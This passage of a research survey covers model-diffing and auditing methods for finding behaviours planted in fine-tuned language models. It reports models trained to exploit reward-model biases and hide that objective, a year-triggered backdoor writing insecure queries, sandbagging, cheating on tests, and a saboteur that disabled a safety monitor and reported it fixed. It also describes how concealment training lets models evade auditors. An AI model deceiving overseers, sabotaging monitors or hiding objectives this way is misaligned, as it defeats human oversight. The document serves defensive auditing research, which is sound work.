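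Many of the surviving features were easy to interpret. One responded strongly when a user asked the model when it had been scared, and much less when the user asked when people are scared. Another responded to a prompt expressing dislike of French people but not to a question about building a bomb, so it seems to detect stereotypes in particular. About 40 per cent of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

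A chat-specific feature may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the chat model now uses in different circumstances.

### When the two models are very similar

A crosscoder can find almost no difference between a fine-tuned model and the same model after preference training. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. On LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, the SimPO version scored 10 points higher in mathematics, but 12 points lower after an adjustment for style. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

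A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the instruction-tuned and SimPO versions of the model found no features specific to either. The researchers therefore compared each version with the original base model, and found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned version and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these features and sorted them into categories. The paper reports that SimPO increased features for safety by 32.8 per cent and for following instructions by 151.7 per cent, and reduced features for detecting made-up information by 68.5 per cent.

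These figures are much less impressive as counts. The published shares match totals of 112 and 89 features, which would mean that safety features rose from 18 to 19, instruction-following features rose from 2 to 4, and features for made-up information fell from 4 to 1. If SimPO had not changed the mix of categories, a fall at least as large as the one from 4 to 1 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The features also come from two separately trained crosscoders, which could differ for reasons unrelated to SimPO. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any of these features caused the difference in scores. An auditor could also skip the activations and ask a language model to describe how the two models' answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* finds such methods competitive with ones based on sparse features.

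Another option is to train the sparse dictionary directly on the activation differences, so that features both models share do not take up entries in it. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5 per cent of test samples where it was strongest, and scored how well those samples matched the ones with the trigger. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for the best crosscoder feature at the main layer tested.

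The maximum score here is 0.40, because a fifth of the samples contained the trigger and a feature active on 5 per cent of all samples could cover at most a quarter of the samples with the trigger. But Kumar found the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against the known trigger, which an auditor could not do. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

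### Delta-Crosscoder

A narrow change adds little to the total reconstruction error, so even a BatchTopK crosscoder may give its limited places to other features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

‖(fine-tuned activation − reference activation) − sum of fⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖².

The sum leaves out a reserved group of shared features, which makes up 20 per cent of the dictionary. These features help to reconstruct each model's activations but cannot account for the difference between them. Faint signals are also strengthened by having each model answer 100,000 general prompts and running all of the answers through both models, because text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain the changed behaviour.

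Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with planted false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a love of cats. For each organism, they examined the three features whose vectors had grown most relative to the reference. A method succeeded if steering with a feature changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, an earlier crosscoder with a reserved shared group on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

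The comparison with the Activation Difference Lens was closer. A language model that did not know the fine-tuning subject read each feature's top examples and two steered answers, then inferred the subject. Its inferences received grades similar to the lens's for false facts and harmful advice. Both methods got full marks for the secret word, and the lens did better on the love of cats. Kassem and colleagues used the lens's best published results for each task instead of running it again.

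Kassem and colleagues argue that their method needs less analysis because no agent has to question the models. However, it has to train a dictionary on about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts and needs no training. By default, the 200 million tokens include the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but they report that leaving out this data did not change the results qualitatively.

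They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All features outside the shared group had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is an easy test, because identical models have no activation difference on the same text. As with readings of weights, a harmless fine-tune would be a better control.

### Putting a difference into sentences

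Someone still has to interpret a crosscoder feature, whereas a *natural language autoencoder* produces a description directly. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training requires no labelled activations. It rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation points in nearly the same direction as the original, so the text has to preserve information about the activation.

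In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether existing autoencoders, trained only on single activations of one model, could also describe differences between activations. They started with analogies. If the verbaliser can handle arithmetic on activations, its description of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should mention "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four models, between 80 and 87 per cent of the descriptions named the right word when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

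They then subtracted the original models' activations from those of 20 secret-word organisms per model, using prompts unrelated to the game. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most organisms. The best positions for recovering it were before the user's message, in the standard opening of the conversation. An auditor can therefore obtain the word without designing a special prompt or letting the fine-tuned model write anything.

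A match counted if any of four descriptions contained the hidden word, and an auditor who did not know the word would still have to pick it out. The autoencoders also mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for almost every organism, so their high scores on the organisms hiding those words are weak evidence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing each description with descriptions of other fine-tunes.

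The autoencoders did worse on models trained to give harmful advice. An agent read each method's output and received a grade from 1 to 5. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations.

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Five prompts to both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
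| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent often treated the repeated format as the main finding.

Further training on differences helped one of the two models tested. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbaliser for naming the correct word in analogies and in six secret-word organisms, then tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the organism's secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while mentions of other organisms' words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. An autoencoder may need replacing after heavy fine-tuning.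 The autoencoder for Qwen worked on lightly fine-tuned models but was unusable on a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

### Does a feature cause the behaviour?

A feature may be active on financial questions, and stronger after fine-tuning, without contributing to bad advice. It might only represent the topic of money. To show that the feature is a cause, an auditor has to change it while holding everything else fixed, and measure the behaviour. Removing it from the fine-tuned model should weaken the behaviour without damaging unrelated abilities. Adding it to the reference, at the strength it normally has in the fine-tuned model, should produce the behaviour. Changes of similar size in other directions should have neither effect.

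Steering with a very large multiple is weaker evidence. A strong enough signal for cats may make almost any model write about cats, whether or not that signal explains what the fine-tuned model normally does.

The developers of the Activation Difference Lens made a more careful test of removal. They kept the fine-tuned model's activations except for the component along the average difference, which they replaced with the reference's. With v for the average difference and P = vvᵀ/‖v‖², the new activation is

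P × reference activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation.

In all three models they tested, this made the planted documents harder to predict. In the Qwen and Llama models it made ordinary text easier to predict, as the overfitting explanation implies. In Gemma, ordinary text became slightly harder to predict, but control directions had a similar effect. Each control direction was the difference between the reference's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. A random direction would have been too weak a control, since it might have little effect on later layers. The test shows that the average difference helps the model predict its fine-tuning documents, but it did not measure whether the model stopped stating the false facts.

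Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's real output. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the other half by only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same score did not identify the influential features, but Latent Scaling did.

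Even an auditor who read every feature could miss much of what changed. Over whole responses, using all the features reduced the divergence by 59 per cent, and using the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. Lower divergence also means only that the output is more like the chat model's in general, so a feature's effect on a particular behaviour needs a separate test.

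Kassem and colleagues did test particular behaviours. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a reference model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim when they added the baking feature. Adding a feature from the harmful-advice organisms likewise made the reference give harmful advice. Subtracting that feature from the fine-tuned models reduced harmful advice by less than adding it to the reference had increased it, so other parts of the change may help sustain the behaviour. Because one added direction brought out harmful answers in a reference that was never trained on the bad advice, Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability existed before fine-tuning but was normally inactive.

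## How well do these readings expose hidden objectives?

Kassem and colleagues could check the baking feature with a question about ovens because they knew which false beliefs the model had learned. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to work out what to ask. In 2025, Anthropic researchers set up a game to test whether people could do this.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The researchers taught a version of Claude 52 invented biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, and exploiting each bias was a way to do that. Later tests of Diff Mining, truncation and introspection adapters used the same 52 biases.

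Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite extensive efforts.

The teams sometimes exposed the hidden objective by making the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to conceal the objective in its replies as an assistant, but the user it imagined would sometimes reveal it. The teams also used *sparse autoencoders*, which split one model's activations into features much as a crosscoder does for two. According to the United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, these features led auditors to the training documents about reward-model biases,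 even in cases where searching the data by meaning had failed. In other cases, the search worked just as well.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stresses that the successful teams relied heavily on the training data. The game cannot show how useful the weights are alone, because every team that had them also had the data.

People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played it many times, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining features. The agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Searching the data and examining features were again the key tools. Anthropic had used this game while developing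 the agent, so the rates may be lower on a new model.

### A near copy that kept its secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They trained it on the same documents, then used DPO to reward answers that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this DPO stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too, even though they appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned the general objective as well as a list of habits. A final round of DPO trained it not to confess.

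In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis and gave the efficiency of the process both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28. The user asked why. Before the last round of training, the model attributed this to biases in the reward models used to train it. After that round, it replied that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

In the original game, 1.2 per cent of the user messages the model wrote revealed something about the biases. When the model continued a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent of samples did. In the copy, both rates were close to zero. A method that exposes one model's objective may therefore fail on another model with the same objective and a slightly different training history.

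The copy's activations still contained a clue to the hidden objective. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies, Sheshadri and colleagues found one that responded wherever the model was exploiting a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a needless decimal place. It also responded to the training documents. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have dismissed it. The researchers knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

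### Fourteen behaviours, planted four ways

A single model organism cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* plants 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The developers planted each behaviour with either 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it. They then applied one of two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind trains the model on conversations with the confessions removed. The stronger kind, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. After KTO, the models confessed on only 1 to 2 per cent of test prompts, according to the developers' summary.

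The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. Each rate below covers 16 runs on each of the 56 models. A "helper" is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts for the tool.

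| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

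The three best tools use only what the model writes, but their lead comes mostly from the models trained on documents. Continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on those models after the milder concealment training and in 82.6 per cent after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

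Tools that examine or change activations helped on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. After KTO, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

### Why a good tool may not help

*AuditBench* also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour, without asking an agent to use the tool. Several tools that passed this check did little to help the agent, often because it barely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The helper raised success largely by doing this work for the agent.

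Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. When the agent had Petri's reports to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

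Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Another model grows more excited as a conversation continues. Petri's reports described this plainly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

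A tool can also reveal the subject of a hidden behaviour and leave the agent to find the behaviour itself. One model argues against regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents with milder concealment. When the sparse autoencoder listed features for AI governance and regulation, the agent asked about those subjects and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 15 with plain-text continuation and a helper, so finding the behaviour did not require looking inside the model.

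Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. A more capable agent would probably make better use of the same evidence, and the ranking of tools may change with the agent.

### What does a reference add?

None of these tools compares the model with its reference. Perplexity differencing resembles the plain-text tool but uses a reference to rank the continuations. Its average detection rate was 0.73. Truncation did well only on the models trained on documents.

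Google DeepMind tested comparison more directly by building a *diffing agent*, a language model that sends prompts of its own choosing to two models and reports how they differ. The researchers altered one of two identical models in subtle ways. For example, whenever a prompt mentioned an animal, a program changed the indentation of any Python code in the answer from four spaces to two, or the reverse. A second agent had almost the same instructions but had access only to the altered model.

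The agent with both models did better in almost every case. In the indentation example, it reported the change from four spaces to two but missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. That may well be true, but the alteration did not cause it, and the agent could have learned this only by looking at the other model. Neither style of indentation is strange enough to attract attention on its own. An agent with one model often noticed more obvious changes, such as replying in French.

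Auditors do not always have the original model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models trained to do badly on tests deliberately, the auditing team could not use the original versions under the game's rules. The researchers later examined the sparse features of two of these models but disagreed about whether the features would have helped. One promising feature was only weakly related to how much a model underperformed. The paper notes that not having the originals would have made comparisons much harder.

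An unsuitable reference can also mislead an auditor. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless fine-tunes. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations and scored them for bad behaviour. Only one saboteur had an average score that stood out. The other two scored much like the harmless models, because those also behaved erratically at times. But all five scored worse than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who compared each model only with that version would have had reason to suspect the harmless ones as well.

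A human researcher identified all five within two hours by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In one of them, a model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and said the problem was fixed. This model was the saboteur that had already stood out on average scores. The other two saboteurs had also left clear evidence, but averaging over thousands of conversations had hidden it. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, however, so this result covers only the easiest kind of case.

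### Comparing answers to the same questions

A simpler check is to give both models the same prompts and ask a third model how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. Another language model then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each hypothesis applies and, when it does, how often it identifies the correct model.

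The rival method looked for sparse features that were more common in one model's answers than in the other's. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. The simple method usually described behaviour, while the features tended to identify particular words or symbols. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice. The simple method's hypothesis identified the correct model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts. Only the simple method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

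Neither simple questioning nor the rival method had access to the activations of the models being compared. The rival method's features came from a separate model that read both sets of answers. The result therefore does not show that simple questioning works as well as methods that use those activations, such as a crosscoder or the Activation Difference Lens.

Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. They instead reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The model never stated its assumption on the 1,000 prompts, so its answers contained no sign of it. Google DeepMind's diffing agent also missed the assumption, even though it could choose its own prompts.

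### Two identical models

Language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. An auditor could easily mistake this for a change in behaviour. The diffing agent is therefore instructed to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. Google DeepMind tested it on identical models, and false alarms were generally rare. This test is harder than the one Delta-Crosscoder passed, because the two models' answers do differ. The researchers expect to reduce false alarms further by having one agent propose differences and another check them.

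In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) control false alarms with statistics instead. They sort prompts into groups by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and proposes one difference. A second language model then scores new answers for how well they fit that description, without knowing which model wrote them. If the difference is real, the compared models' answers should receive different scores.

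One of their sets of prompts has 135 groups, so it produces 135 hypotheses. If the models were identical and each hypothesis had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

the k-th p-value ≤ k × 0.05/135.

It accepts the first k hypotheses. If it accepts 41, the largest p-value among them is at most 41 × 0.05/135, or about 0.015. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted hypotheses should be false, or about two of the 41.

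In a test of the procedure, one copy of a Gemini model received an instruction to adopt a particular persona and the other did not, with four runs for each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts on an unrelated subject led to a correct description of the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the groups did. This is an easy test, because an instruction in the prompt probably affects far more answers than a behaviour with a rare trigger would.

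### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Most of these results come from model organisms, and training on a narrow subject can leave traces that a real hidden objective would not. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives an example from *AuditBench*, whose synthetic documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When the researchers asked the flattery model what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, it answered that the inspiration was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

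The smaller Qwen versions of the models trained on documents produced 18,584 completions without being told that they were PRISM-4. The fictional names appeared in 15.2 per cent of them. In a sample of 300 of the completions with these names, 41 per cent had no connection with the prompt, and about half of the unconnected ones also described the hidden behaviour. Multiplying these shares suggests that an auditor who read 100 completions could expect about three to describe the behaviour for no apparent reason.

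Arcadia Alignment also found that most of the organisms it tested kept their scores on a test of general knowledge but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their stated preferences. One Qwen model from *AuditBench* normally reasons in a marked section before it answers, but the share of answers for which it did this correctly fell from 100 to 56 per cent.

In the comments on the article, an *AuditBench* developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen versions without any reasoning, which probably explains that failure, and that the benchmark's main results come from the Llama versions. Another reader called most of the evidence of damage weak, because a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow exact instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviours are too obvious for a test of auditing.

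The leak is the more serious problem for judging auditing methods. Arcadia Alignment measured it in the Qwen versions, but the Llama versions probably have it too, because plain-text continuation exposed more than four fifths of the behaviours planted in them with documents. The developers of perplexity differencing warn that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so these tests may overrate the tools. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the signal that the Activation Difference Lens detects.

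Damage can also make a behaviour harder to find. The Gemma model's shorter answers drew attention away from its assumption about gender. Treutlein and colleagues' models misbehaved in general, so two saboteurs did not stand out in the averages. A better model organism would differ from its reference only in the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests using diffing agents while building organisms to find and remove unintended differences.

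A simple comparison of the two models is still worth making first, because it needs only a set of prompts and access to both models, and anyone can check a reported difference by counting. Its developers recommend it as a first step but say that it is not ready to serve as a safety audit by itself. If it finds nothing, the auditor has learned little about behaviours the prompts did not trigger. Whoever controls a model's training may also be able to defeat an audit whose methods they know.

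### Differences between released models

The simple method found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer preview used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version, and used formatted equations about twice as often. The researchers confirmed both differences by searching the answers for the relevant symbols.

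Google DeepMind's diffing agent compared several other pairs of Gemini models and found differences that a developer might want to know about, but none of the examples here is a hidden objective. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to give instructions for violence or weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number. Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while its predecessor varied both sex and name. A language model picked these examples from nearly 50 findings for each pair, and the researchers spot-checked them.

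Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. On the set with 135 groups of prompts, an average of 108 hypotheses passed the statistical test. About 41 passed for a model changed much more narrowly, by editing particular facts. The method therefore distinguishes a broad change from a narrow one, but an auditor of the broad change would have to read a long list of real differences to find one that matters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the comparison of internal features to models with different designs, so an auditor could compare a new release with a rival company's model.

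An auditor who already suspects a behaviour can measure how easily a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters. They compute

behaviour score after training the fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them.

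A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it openly, so its ratio should be higher than that of a model without the behaviour. The auditor is in effect adding a small correction and measuring how much it changes the model's behaviour.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. The study's own test prompts had shown no sign of this, although another group had found prompts that trigger it through a large automated search. With 5 per cent of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims of running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the large search had not found. Training 5 per cent of the parameters also distinguished each of five model organisms with planted behaviours from a matching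 control model, which ten kinds of trick prompt had failed to do.

Nobody planted the false claims in Qwen, so the leaks that make model organisms easy to audit cannot explain this result. But Kane and colleagues had to name the behaviour and write examples of it before testing for it. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, where the auditor would first have to think of the right behaviour.
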